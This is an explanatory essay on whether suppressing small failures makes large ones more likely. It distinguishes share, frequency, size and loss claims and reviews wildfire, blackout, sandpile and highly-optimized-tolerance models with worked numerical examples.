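# Whether suppressing frequent small failures makes rare large failures more likely

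## What the question means and how to recognise an answer

People who manage hazardous systems spend much of their time on small failures. Fire crews put out brush fires, grid operators stop local outages from spreading, and developers of AI models train away faults that users report. Suppression here means any measure that stops frequent small failures from happening or spreading. Foresters, power engineers and others have worried that suppression, though it usually looks like good management, can make a system more vulnerable to rare, very large failures.

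Wildfire in the United States is the familiar example. The US Forest Service and its partners estimate that they put out 98% of wildfires before the fires pass 100 acres, or about 40 hectares (Avitt 2022, *The 98% Suppression Rate*). The other 2% include the fires that reach the news and can take months to contain. Anyone who looks only at the fires that still grow large will see mostly extreme ones, and may conclude that suppression made them extreme. That may be true, because vegetation that a small fire would have burned is still there to feed a bigger one. But suppression may only have removed small fires from the group being examined, and the big ones would have burned anyway.

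### Four claims that sound alike

The sentence "suppressing small failures makes large ones worse" can mean at least four things. The share claim is that large failures become a bigger fraction of all failures. The frequency claim is that more large failures happen per year. The size claim is that each large failure is larger or does more damage. The loss claim is that total expected loss rises, where expected loss is the yearly loss from failures of every size, averaged over a very long run.

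Only the loss claim implies that suppression does more harm than good, and it is the hardest to establish. For it to hold, the frequency claim or the size claim must be true, and the added losses from large failures must exceed the losses that suppression prevents. *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades* (Motter and Yang, 2017) defines the risk of a spreading failure as its probability times its cost, and recommends this measure for cases where stopping frequent failures makes huge ones more likely.

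A hypothetical system shows how much the claims can differ. Each year it has 100 small failures, each causing a loss of 1. On average, it also has one large failure every ten years, causing a loss of 1,000. The expected annual loss is 200, half from small failures and half from large ones. Suppression then prevents 90 of the small failures each year.

| | Before suppression | After, large failures as frequent as before | After, at break-even |
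|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures per year | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Large failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Large failures as a share of all failures | 0.10% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| Expected loss per year | 200 | 110 | 200 |

In the middle column, the share of failures that are large has risen about tenfold, but only because there are fewer small ones. This is the composition effect. Large failures are as frequent and as costly as they were, and the expected loss has fallen by 90 a year. At 1,000 each, it would take 0.09 more large failures a year to cancel that benefit, which would nearly double their rate, from 0.1 to 0.19.

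That threshold depends heavily on how bad a large failure is. The break-even rise in frequency equals the yearly saving divided by the cost of one large failure, so if a large failure costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, a rise from 0.1 to 0.109 is enough to cancel the saving. Suppression can tolerate a sizeable rise when large failures are only ten or a hundred times worse than small ones, but very little when they are ruinous.

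The composition effect also appears in wildfire simulations. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, simulated thousands of fires under identical physical conditions and varied only how hard crews fought them. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area with no suppression and 91% with maximum suppression, even though suppression reduced the total area burned. Fuel build-up cannot explain the shift, because the compared fires had the same fuel. Crews can stop low-intensity fires but not the most intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly intense. Kreider and colleagues call this the "suppression bias" and distinguish it from the "suppression paradox", the slower process in which unburned fuel makes later fires harder to put out. The bias harms plants and animals that depend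 on mild fires, but it does not support the claim that suppressing small failures makes large ones more frequent.

A steady share of large failures can also mislead, because the share alone doesn't show whether large failures have become more or less frequent. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues (2011) simulated a power grid that engineers keep upgrading. They concluded that mitigation can make blackouts of all sizes rarer without changing the ratio of large to small ones. They also found that, in some cases, efforts to reduce small blackouts made large ones more frequent in absolute terms.

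### How a small failure becomes a large one

Many large failures are cascades, in which each failing part overloads or triggers others. A cascade differs somewhat from an epidemic. As Motter and Yang point out, a power station may survive the loss of any one connected station but fail when several are lost at once, and it may fail even when none of its close neighbours has.

The simplest mathematical model, a branching process, ignores such detail and tracks only the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Call that number μ. One initial failure leads on average to μ failures in the next round, μ² in the round after that, and so on. For μ below 1 the expected total is

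1 + μ + μ² + μ³ + … = 1/(1 − μ),

which is 2 failures when μ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once μ exceeds 1, a single failure has some chance of never dying out, which in a real system means going on until little is left to fail. The value μ = 1 is the critical point of this model. More generally, a critical point is the level of load or connection at which a small trigger can first spread through the whole system. Load is whatever builds up and feeds a failure: fuel in a forest, power flow on a line, debt in a bank. More load generally means a higher μ, and close to the critical point a little more of it makes an enormous difference.

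*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) illustrates this with London's Millennium Bridge on the day it opened in June 2000. Each walker pushes a bridge slightly from side to side, and in a crowd walking at random the pushes should cancel out. But when the deck moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment, which moved the deck further, and some pedestrians ended up clinging to the rails. In later tests, the bridge's engineers found that movement grew only slightly as the crowd increased to 156 people, the critical point, and grew sharply when ten more joined.

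Danielsson and Shin use the bridge to distinguish shocks that arrive from outside a system from risk that the system itself generates and amplifies. A roulette player faces external risk, because no bet affects the wheel. In poker, the result depends on what the other players do, and Danielsson and Shin think financial markets in a crisis are much more like poker. Schweitzer (2026) makes the same distinction in *Resilience*. A town's collapse does not affect the chance of another earthquake, whereas a few failures in a power grid can cause more failures.

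If large failures are caused entirely from outside the system, suppressing small ones cannot change how often large ones occur, and any rise in their share only reflects the drop in small failures. Suppression can make large failures more frequent only if it changes something inside the system that they depend on, such as the amount of load. The trigger can still be external. A gust of wind may have started the bridge moving, but whether the movement grew depended on the number of people on it.

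Suppression can also increase exposure, which is the people, property or tasks that would be harmed if a protection failed. This makes an outside shock more harmful without changing how often it occurs. The official definition, in *Exposure* (2017) by the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), covers people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. A levee doesn't affect rainfall, but if it encourages people to build on the land behind it, a flood that overtops it will destroy more than the same flood would have before.

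### Why the tail is hard to measure

The tail of a distribution of failure sizes is the part that contains the rare, very large failures. How much it matters depends on how fast frequency falls as size rises. Under a power law, frequency falls as a fixed power of size. If the chance that a failure reaches size x is proportional to 1/x, failures ten times as large are ten times as rare, at every scale. Under an exponential fall, each fixed addition to size divides the chance by the same factor, so large sizes soon become practically impossible. If one failure in ten reaches size 10, then one in a hundred reaches size 100 under this power law, compared with one in ten billion under an exponential fall.

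North American blackouts look much more like the power law. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, found that in the western grid the chance of exceeding a given size falls roughly as 1/x over the tail. Costs rise at least in proportion to size, so the rare, large blackouts account for most of the risk (probability times cost). Under the paper's preferred cost assumption, blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry more than ten times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000. Under a more cautious assumption, they carry between two and three times the risk.

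Those estimates rest on few events. The western record contains 111 blackouts above 100 megawatts in 22 years, about five a year. Their sizes varied so much that the average for a single year fell within 500 megawatts of the long-run average of about 1,500 only 15% of the time. Carreras and colleagues calculated that even 50 years of records would leave an uncertainty of about 280 megawatts in the average.

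The shape of the tail is just as hard to determine. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Their blackout data held 211 events, only about 59 of them in the tail. A power law fitted these acceptably, but the test could not reliably show that it fitted better than even an exponential. For wildfires on US federal land, they ruled out a pure power law. They also warn that two curves can be indistinguishable over the observed range yet give enormously different answers for events beyond it, which are the events that matter for the question about suppression.

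In the invented system, it would be hard to detect that the rate of large failures had nearly doubled. The system would average two large failures in twenty years at the old rate of 0.1 a year, and 3.8 at the break-even rate of 0.19. If the failures occur independently at random, a system at the break-even rate will still have two or fewer in about 27% of twenty-year periods, and a system at the old rate will have four or more in about 14%. An ordinary statistical test would need roughly a century of records to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, even if someone knew the old rate exactly.

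Delay also makes the effect of suppression harder to measure, because the benefit arrives at once while load and exposure may take decades to build up, and over decades the climate, the technology and the size of the population change too. There is also usually no comparable untreated case. Kreider and colleagues write that for wildfire there are "virtually no control landscapes", since crews suppress some fires even in remote wilderness. Small failures also often go unrecorded. Data on firefighting effort generally cover only the larger fires, and US utilities have to report a blackout only if it passes certain thresholds, one of which is 50,000 customers without power for an hour. A share computed from such records depends partly on where the threshold is set.

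For these reasons, much of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers can run the same system with and without suppression for as many simulated years as they like. This isolates the effect of suppression, but whether load builds up, and how fast, depends on what the modellers assumed.

### Two theories, and what a good case needs

Two theories suggest why suppressing small failures might change how often large ones occur, and not only their share of all failures. One is self-organized criticality (SOC), which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. It holds that slow build-up and sudden release keep a system near its critical point without anyone tuning it. In such a system, large events start in the same way as small ones and grow by chance, so load that a small event would have released may instead feed a large one.

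Highly optimized tolerance (HOT), which Carlson and Doyle proposed in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998), is the theory that systems designed or evolved to withstand expected shocks become robust to those but fragile to rare or unforeseen ones. Large failures happen in places that have little protection because shocks there are rare.

A power law in the data does not show which theory applies, or that either does. Both mechanisms can produce one, as Marković and Gros (2013) explain in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, and so can several others. Carlson and Doyle regard a power law as the least important of the features they list for HOT. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) points out that identifying SOC also requires evidence of a restoring tendency, which pushes the system back towards its critical state after it has moved away.

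So a good case has to rest on more than the shape of a curve. It should supply:

- A comparison without suppression. This might be a neighbouring region with a different policy, an earlier period, or a simulation. An earlier period is the weakest of these, because so much else changes with time.
- Enough time for the system to adjust. Load, exposure and people's habits all have to respond, and a study that stops after a few years will tend to flatter suppression.
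- A count of large failures per year, against a fixed definition of "large", as well as their share. To reach the loss claim it also needs their cost, and the savings from the small failures that no longer happen.

Few real cases will meet all these criteria. Where large failures are too rare to count, researchers can sometimes measure the load directly, through fuel per hectare, spare capacity on power lines or borrowing by banks. A rise in load after suppression begins doesn't prove that large failures have become more likely, but it is much better evidence than a rise in their share of all failures, because having fewer small failures raises that share even if large ones are no more likely.

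## Sandpile models: how stopping small cascades enlarges the largest

The sandpile that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld used to introduce self-organized criticality (SOC) is about the simplest system in which suppressing small failures makes very large ones more frequent, not just a larger share of all failures. In their 1987 version, sand sits on a square grid and falls off the edge. Later researchers moved the model onto networks, which make the calculations easier and are a little more like a power grid or banks that lend to each other.

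### How the sandpile works

Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, use a random network in which every node has three neighbours. Sand stands for load, and a node can hold at most two grains. The model repeats these steps:

1. One grain lands on a randomly chosen node.
2. If that node now has three grains, it topples: it sends one grain to each neighbour and ends up empty.
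3. Each grain on the move has a small chance, ε, of disappearing on the way. This is dissipation, and it is the only way out for the sand.
4. Any neighbour that now has three grains topples too, and so on until every node is back within its capacity. Only then does the next grain land.

A node with two grains is full, because one more will topple it. The size of a cascade is the number of topplings, which is zero if the grain settles.

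The amount of sand on the network adjusts itself. When there is little, most grains settle and the load grows. When there is a lot, cascades run so far that they lose more than one grain per drop on average, and the load shrinks. The load therefore stays near the level at which average losses equal the sand added, which provides the restoring tendency that SOC needs. The smaller ε is, the further cascades have to run to lose a grain, and the closer the network is to its critical point. In the limit of a huge network and vanishing ε, it reaches that point, and the frequency of cascades of size s falls as s^(−3/2). The probability of a cascade of at least size s then falls as s^(−1/2), so raising the size threshold a hundredfold makes cascades only ten times as rare. This tail is even heavier than the one Carreras and colleagues found for blackouts in western North America.

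The balance between sand in and sand out also fixes the average size of a cascade. Take ε = 0.05. Each toppling sends out three grains and loses 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 of a grain on average, while each drop adds one. Write ⟨s⟩ for the average number of topplings per drop, counting the drops that topple nothing. Over the long run

3ε⟨s⟩ = 1,

so ⟨s⟩ = 1/0.15, or about 6.7. How often cascades start does not appear in this equation.

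### Fewer cascades from the same sand

Noël and colleagues then add a controller who can influence only where each new grain lands, by setting the probability μ that it lands on a full node and starts a cascade. (Earlier, μ was the branching number, which is written R below.) Without control, μ is the fraction of nodes that are full. Lowering μ is suppression, which Noël and colleagues liken to putting out every forest fire or engineering a power grid to prevent all blackouts, including small ones. Raising it is like setting off snow avalanches on purpose.

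Because the average stays at 6.7 topplings per drop, rarer cascades have to be larger on average. At μ = 0.05, a cascade starts once in twenty drops, so it must remove twenty grains on average, which takes about 133 topplings at 0.15 of a grain per toppling. At μ = 0.99, almost every drop starts a cascade, and the average cascade has about 6.7 topplings. In general, the average cascade has 1/(3εμ) topplings.

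A larger average could in principle come from cascades that are all moderately large. It doesn't here, because holding cascades back also moves the network towards its critical point. A cascade passes from one node to the next only if the grain survives the trip and the next node is already full. Let φ be the chance that a neighbour of a full node is also full. Apart from the first node, each one that topples has two neighbours that have not yet toppled, so on average it topples

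R = 2(1 − ε)φ

more. This is the branching number, and R = 1 is the critical point. When few drops start cascades, sand accumulates, φ rises and R rises with it, until the occasional cascade is big enough to carry off what has built up. Putting the sand balance into the branching model gives

R = 2(1 − 3εμ)/(2 + 3εμ).

With ε = 0.05, R is 0.79 at μ = 0.99 and 0.989 at μ = 0.05, and it approaches 1 as μ approaches zero. So a controller can push a network that starts safely below its critical point to that point just by avoiding cascades. The formula ignores that a node can topple more than once in a cascade, but its predictions fit simulations on a million nodes well.

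These effects come from a small increase in load, with φ rising from about 0.42 at μ = 0.99 to about 0.52 at μ = 0.05.

*Controlling Cost in Sandpile Models Through Local Adjustment of Drive* (Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi, 2019) reports much the same result on a 256-by-256 square grid, with a controller that has far less information. Before each drop, the controller compares a random site with its eight neighbours and puts the grain on whichever has the least sand. Avalanches of fewer than ten topplings almost vanished, and most other sizes became rarer too, some by a factor of more than a thousand. But the tail of the size distribution, which had ended at about 10,000 topplings, now extended to about a million. The grid has about 65,000 sites, so in an avalanche of a million topplings each site topples more than ten times on average. The share of full sites rose only from 44% to about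 49%.

In the Manna model, a sandpile in which toppling grains go in random directions, the average load hardly changed, yet the largest avalanches again became much larger. This is a problem for using load to estimate the risk of failures too rare to count. The arrangement of the load matters as well as the amount, so a manager who tracked only the total would have missed the increased risk.

### When the saving is worth it

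If the cost of a cascade is proportional to its size, μ does not affect the total cost of cascades, because the average number of topplings per drop is fixed. μ matters only if cost grows faster than size. Noël and colleagues give several reasons why it might, such as government penalties, lost customer confidence and knock-on damage to other infrastructure.

In one of their examples, a cascade of size s costs 0.01 × s^1.3, and each drop that starts no cascade earns a credit of 1, since infrastructure and investments usually make money on uneventful days. To find the average cost, they assume that cascade sizes follow the s^(−3/2) power law up to an exponential cut-off, which the sand balance determines. For ε = 0.05, this gives roughly the following.

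| | μ = 0.05 | μ = 0.24 | μ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of a cascade that starts | 133 | 28 | 6.7 |
| Size at which the tail cuts off | 38,000 | 1,600 | 90 |
| Drops that start a cascade above 10,000 topplings | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 4 million | practically none |
| Average cost of cascades per drop | 1.04 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Average cost after the credit for quiet drops | 0.09 | −0.35 | 0.17 |

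Net cost is lowest at μ ≈ 0.24, where the credits outweigh the cost of cascades. Above that value, the controller gives up quiet drops to prevent large cascades that are already rare. Below it, the credits from extra quiet drops don't make up for the more frequent large cascades. With a different cost function, in which each toppling beyond the first thousand costs much more than the ones before, the best μ is about 0.375, because it is worth allowing more small cascades when cost rises more steeply with size.

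In this model, suppression makes very large cascades more frequent in absolute terms, not just a larger share of all cascades. But the result depends on what counts as large. Cascades above 10,000 topplings are around 500 times as frequent at μ = 0.05 as at μ = 0.24, where suppression is weaker. Those above 1,000 happen about once in a thousand drops at either setting, so someone using that threshold would conclude that the extra suppression had done no harm.

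Parsaeifard and Moghimi-Araghi dispute the credit for quiet drops, arguing that a very small avalanche is hardly different from none and that nobody benefits from the absence of a tiny earthquake. Without the credit, the cost keeps falling as μ rises to 0.99, as the fourth row of the table shows, and there would be no reason to suppress anything. They seem right about earthquakes, but even a small blackout means a power company must send out crews and answer angry customers, so some fixed reward for a quiet day seems reasonable.

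Encouraging small cascades also has a limit, because μ cannot exceed 1. If ε were 0.001 instead of 0.05, cascades would still average about 333 topplings even if every drop started one.

### Isolated networks and hardened nodes

An operator can prevent small failures by changing where load arrives or by cutting connections through which failures spread from outside. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated the second method with two sandpile networks of 2,000 nodes each, where each node had probability p of being linked to the other network.

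Small cascades, of up to about 50 topplings, become steadily more common within a network as p rises, so an operator judged on them would want no links to the neighbouring network. But going from almost no links to p ≈ 0.075 cuts the chance of a cascade that topples more than half of a network by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbs some of the excess load and usually does not send it back. Beyond that point the chance rises again, because more links make it easier for cascades to spread in from the neighbouring network and also add capacity. A node's capacity in this model depends on its number of links, so a better connected network holds more sand.

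That extra sand also affects the two networks as a whole, whose largest cascades keep growing as p rises. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues ran a version in which a node gives up an internal link for each external one, so total capacity stays the same. The growth largely disappeared, so it was mostly caused by the extra load rather than the connection itself. An operator can therefore reduce large failures in its own network while making the largest failures in the combined system somewhat larger.

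Brummitt and colleagues found the same pattern, at least for small numbers of links, when they used the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. They acknowledge that the sand in their model does not follow the physical laws that determine how power divides among lines.

Another common practice is to strengthen whatever has just failed. Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, model this without a sandpile, using nodes that are either weak or strong. At each step the simulation picks a node at random. If it is strong, it becomes weak. If it is weak, it fails, and any weak node next to a failed one fails too. Afterwards all the nodes recover, and each weak node that failed has a small chance of coming back strong.

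The sizes of cascades depend on whether strong nodes can fail. If they can't, each cascade stays within one cluster of weak nodes, and sizes follow a power law with a cut-off. If a strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed, some cascades also take down more than 99.9% of the network. Lin and colleagues call these cascades "dragon kings", and they are much more frequent than an extension of the power law would predict.

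Large cascades happen because strong nodes can stop small failures but often not large ones. When a small cluster of weak nodes fails, each strong node on its border will probably have only one failed neighbour, and will hold. A large cluster is likely to include two neighbours of some strong node. That node then fails, and the failure spreads to the next cluster of weak nodes, which puts more strong nodes at risk. The size of initial failure at which this becomes likely grows roughly as the number of nodes in the network to the power 0.59, so in a network a hundred times larger, the initial failure needs to be only about fifteen times larger.

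Strengthening nodes can still help prevent large failures. Without any strengthening, every node would end up weak and any failure would spread everywhere. Lin and colleagues found that strengthening failed nodes slightly more often makes system-wide failures much rarer, and other large failures too. But system-wide failures became more frequent when they put the same effort into strengthening weak nodes picked at random instead of nodes that had just failed. This is probably because large clusters fail more often and lose more nodes each time, so repairing after failures concentrates effort on the clusters that matter most, while random upgrades spread it more thinly.

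Their remedy goes further in that direction. Without needing a map of the whole network, the controller samples a few weak nodes, finds which of them belongs to the largest cluster, and strengthens a node in that cluster. Sampling three to seven nodes cut the frequency of system-wide failures by orders of magnitude, again for the same effort. The size of the first cluster to fail predicted very well whether a failure would become system-wide, whereas the overall share of weak nodes was mostly a poor predictor of when such a failure would come.

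### Releasing load early or taking it away

If holding back small cascades is the problem, one answer is to trigger them deliberately. Cajueiro and Andrade (2010), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, took this idea from engineers who trigger snow avalanches to protect skiers. In their sandpile, sand moves only downhill. Their controller copies one region of the pile and uses the copy to simulate the next grain landing on each site. If the avalanche would reach four or more topplings, the controller empties that site in advance by pushing its grain to one of the two sites below.

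This made large avalanches much rarer, even counting the ones that the controller set off. The controller intervened about once every three time steps. Raising the limit from four topplings to eight reduced this to about once every eight time steps, but weakened control over large avalanches. Setting off full sites at random, just as often, was much less effective.

In a companion paper, *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks*, Cajueiro and Andrade (2010) found a rule that needs less computation and no simulated copy. The controller watches only the most connected nodes and topples any that is one grain short of its limit. The rule worked on two kinds of artificial network and on the layout of the western US power grid, and again it easily outperformed random triggering. These interventions spread the sand out without removing any, so less of it sits on a few well-connected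 nodes from which a cascade could reach much of the network.

Removing sand altogether does something that triggering and steering cannot do in the network of Noël and colleagues, which is to lower the average. Suppose that a controller takes out a fraction q of the sand that arrives. The balance becomes

3ε⟨s⟩ = 1 − q,

so removing half of it halves the average number of topplings per drop, from 6.7 to 3.3. The same equation shows what it would take to make suppression safe. At μ = 0.05, keeping the average cascade at 6.7 topplings instead of 133 would mean removing 95% of the incoming sand, exactly the share of drops that no longer start a cascade. Load that no longer leaves in small cascades has to leave in some other way, as it does when foresters use prescribed burning to remove fuel.

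Emptying a single site only slightly reduces the expected avalanche size. In *Optimal Local Interventions in the Two-Dimensional Abelian Sandpile Model*, De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) calculated the exact effect of emptying one site in a square block of full sites just before a grain lands somewhere in the block. In a five-by-five block, the best choice reduces the expected avalanche from 28.3 topplings to 26.3. In a ten-by-ten block, it reduces it from about 157 to 154. In any block of at least five by five, the best sites to empty are in the third ring from the centre, away from its corners. Emptying a central site shrinks the largest avalanches but doesn't affect those that start further out, while emptying a site near the edge affects more avalanches but shrinks each only slightly.

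Continuing to remove grains for as long as sand arrives is much more effective, as de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Avalanche Sizes in the Abelian Sandpile Model*. Before each new grain, their controller may remove one grain, with a penalty equal to β topplings. They ask which sites are worth keeping clear in the long run, and fully answer this for a line of sites where sand falls off both ends. If the line has L sites, with L odd, removing grains is worthwhile when β is below (L + 1)²/8. The lower β is, the wider the strip the controller should clear in the middle. For nine sites, the policies are as follows.

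| Cost of removing a grain (in topplings) | Sites to keep clear | Average topplings per new grain | Removals per new grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | All nine | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | Middle seven | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 3 to 6 | Middle five | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 6 to 10 | Middle three | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 to 12.5 | Middle one | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| Above 12.5 | None | 9.17 | 0 |

The middle matters most because sand there has the longest way to go. If nobody intervenes, a grain at position x accounts for x(L + 1 − x)/2 future topplings on average, which is 12.5 in the middle of this line and 4.5 at either end. Removing a grain from the middle is worthwhile as long as the burden of removing it is smaller than that of the topplings it prevents. Clearing the middle site whenever it fills up cuts the average from 9.17 topplings per added grain to 2.22. The threshold for worthwhile removal grows with the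 square of the line's length, reaching 1,250 topplings per grain on a line of 99 sites.

These thresholds count every toppling equally, so a thousand small avalanches count as much as one avalanche a thousand times larger. De Jongh and colleagues suggest that the best policies may do more to prevent catastrophes if large avalanches do disproportionately more damage, but they leave that case to future work.

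### What the models leave out

In the network of Noël and colleagues, sand arrives at a constant rate and can leave only when something topples. The argument against suppression in this model depends entirely on that assumption. Real load often drains away without a failure, for example when dead wood rots or borrowers repay their debts, and in the balance equation such a drain has the same effect as removal. If most of the load would have drained away anyway, stopping small failures causes little extra load to build up. Inflow and capacity can also change. For example, a utility may respond to a blackout by building new lines, a feedback that some blackout simulations include.

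The controller in that model can prevent a cascade from starting but cannot stop one that has begun, whereas firefighters and grid operators spend much of their effort on stopping the spread. Whether stopping the spread would help depends on what happens to the load. If the load stays in the system, the same balance applies and the load will have to come out later. If the measure also removes some load, it works like a higher ε and lowers the average.

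In the sandpile, toppled nodes return to service immediately, nothing is damaged and nobody is hurt, so the model has no equivalent of exposure. De Jongh, Járai and colleagues say that it shares only broad qualitative features with real avalanches. Its numbers, such as the best value of μ or the 70% reduction from linking two networks, are not estimates for any real system.

Noël and colleagues run a great many cascades before they begin to count, so that the amount of sand has settled at its new level. Their results therefore leave out the early period of suppression, when the sand is still building up.

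## Highly optimized tolerance: how designing for common shocks worsens rare ones

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) applies to systems in which, unlike in a sandpile, people usually decide where the weak points will be. Engineers choose which lines get spare capacity, and foresters choose where to cut firebreaks. Because money and land are limited, protecting one place often leaves less for another. According to HOT, suppression can therefore worsen large failures even when no load builds up, if the protection against common failures was taken from somewhere else.

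### A forest planted for yield

Carlson and Doyle explain the idea with a toy forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding one tree. A single spark lands on one site. If the site is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the fraction of sites that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land. Adding a tree adds timber, but it may also join two patches that would otherwise have burned separately.

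Planting trees at random gives a poor yield. When trees are sparse, nearly all of them survive, but there are few to harvest. Above the critical density, about 59% for a large square grid, one connected patch runs through the whole forest and a single spark can destroy much of it. A randomly planted forest therefore yields the most near that density.

In Carlson and Doyle's model, a forester knows how likely a spark is at each site. In their example, sparks are most common near one corner and quickly become rarer away from it. The forester starts with bare ground and adds one tree at a time, always where it raises the expected yield most. The forest keeps filling up past the critical density, until the yield exceeds 0.9. On a very large grid, the best yield approaches 1, because trees cover almost every site and almost none burn.

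Unlike a random forest, the finished forest has unbroken lines of empty sites that divide it into compact patches. Near the dangerous corner, the lines are close together and the patches are small. Far from it, there are few lines and some very large patches. This layout depends on where the forester expects sparks. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best patches would all be the same size. If the forester knew where the next spark would land, they would only need to leave that site empty.

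Carlson and Doyle give four signatures of a HOT system:

- It performs well and withstands the shocks it was designed for.
- It is extremely sensitive to design flaws and to shocks that nobody planned for.
- It has a specialised structure that would almost never arise by chance.
- The sizes of its failures follow a power law.

The second signature matters most for suppression. If one tree grows in a firebreak, fire can leak into the next patch, whereas one extra tree in a random forest makes no difference to the statistics. A change in where sparks land can do even more harm. Carlson and Doyle consider a forest laid out for sparks that cluster in one area, and then spread the sparks evenly. The frequency of fires now rises in proportion to their size, whereas the largest fires had previously been the rarest.

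The forest can be so vulnerable partly because its barriers let it hold far more trees than a random forest safely could, so there is more to burn when a barrier fails.

### Dividing a fixed amount of protection

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, replace the grid with a short piece of algebra. A shock of kind *i* has probability pᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ, which falls as the protection against it, rᵢ, rises. The designer has a total amount of protection R and chooses how to divide it so as to minimise the average loss

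J = Σ pᵢlᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢ ≤ R.

In the simplest version, l = 1/r, so doubling the protection halves the loss. Doyle and Carlson's formula also subtracts a constant so that full protection brings the loss to zero, but this does not affect the best division. Adding protection against shock *i* reduces the average loss at a rate of pᵢ/rᵢ². At the best division, this rate is the same for every shock, because otherwise the designer could reduce the average loss by moving protection to the shock with the higher rate. Protection is therefore proportional to the square root of probability.

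Suppose total protection is 1 and there are two kinds of shock, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The square roots of these probabilities are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the common shock gets 91% of the protection and the rare one 9%. The table compares this design with three others. The last column shows the results for the same designs when the rare shock is ten times as likely as the designer believed.

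| Design | Protection (common, rare) | Loss from a common shock | Loss from a rare shock | Average loss | Average loss if the rare shock has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.50, 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimised | 0.91, 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Optimised, with the budget doubled | 1.82, 0.18 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Equal split, plus 0.41 for the common shock only | 0.91, 0.50 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

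The rare shock gets nine times as much protection as its 1% probability might suggest, yet it still does ten times as much damage as the common one. With many kinds of shock, the same rule produces a power law in which a shock a hundred times rarer causes a loss ten times as large. The gap is wider in a two-dimensional forest, where halving the distance between firebreaks cuts the area of each patch to a quarter, and a shock a hundred times rarer burns about 22 times as much forest.

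Moving from the equal split to the optimised design nearly halves the loss from each common failure but raises the loss from a rare shock from 2 to 11, so the claim that rare failures become larger is true. The claim that large failures become more likely is also true if "large" means a loss above 5, because such losses used to be impossible and now follow one shock in a hundred. But the average loss falls by 40%, so the optimised design is still the better choice if the designer has the probabilities right and cares only about the average.

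The optimised design relies on accurate probabilities. It beats the equal split only while the true probability of the rare shock is below about 9%. At 10% its average loss is 2.1, slightly worse than if the designer had ignored the probabilities. A designer who knew the true figure would have divided the protection 75 to 25, for an average loss of 1.6. The mistake is easy to make, because even if the true probability is 10%, a record of twenty shocks has a 12% chance of containing no rare ones. Doyle and Carlson warn that such misjudgements can be disastrous, particularly for rare shocks, which have little protection to begin with.

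The last two rows of the table show suppression that doesn't take protection from anything else. Doubling the budget and dividing it in the same way halves both losses. Giving the common shock extra protection reduces its loss to 1.1, the same as in the optimised design, but leaves the loss from a rare shock at 2. So in this model, moving protection towards common failures makes rare ones worse, but adding protection doesn't have to.

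It may be hard to tell which of these has happened in a real system, because staff time and attention are also limited, and an organisation can move them without changing its budget.

### Hares, tortoises and the rare spark

A forester who averages over every possible spark takes the rare ones into account. Many systems improve by a cruder method, in which whatever has done well recently survives. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated both methods with a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduce, mutate and compete for space. Each forest is a grid of 16 by 16 sites, with sparks again concentrated in one corner.

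The two types differ only in how the simulation scores them. A "tortoise" is scored on its average yield over all possible sparks. A "hare" is scored on its yield after a single spark, which the simulation draws at random each generation and uses for every hare. Forests with the lowest scores die, as does any forest whose yield falls below 0.4. The simulation always keeps the 50 best of each type, so neither can disappear.

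Both types evolve barriers near the dangerous corner. The tortoises also keep a barrier across the far side of the grid, where sparks seldom land. The hares lose theirs because in most generations it only takes up space that could hold trees. Until a spark lands in the far corner, the hares have the higher yield and take nearly all of the space, leaving the tortoises with their minimum of 50. When one does land there, it burns so many of each hare's trees that the hares fall to their own minimum of 50. The tortoises survive and multiply until the population is full again and the hares outcompete them.

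When Zhou and colleagues removed the guaranteed places, one type took over within about ten generations, largely by luck. Tortoises that took over lasted indefinitely, but hares that took over grew denser and less protected until a rare spark killed them all.

On larger grids, the tortoises' losses had a power-law tail. The hares' tail was heavier still, and extrapolating from their smaller losses would underestimate how many very large ones they had.

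In a related version, some forests evolved where sparks fell evenly and developed a regular grid of barriers. These generalists almost never suffered a large extinction, but specialists outcompeted them wherever sparks were concentrated in one area. After a rare spark wiped out the specialists, generalists took their place and gradually specialized too.

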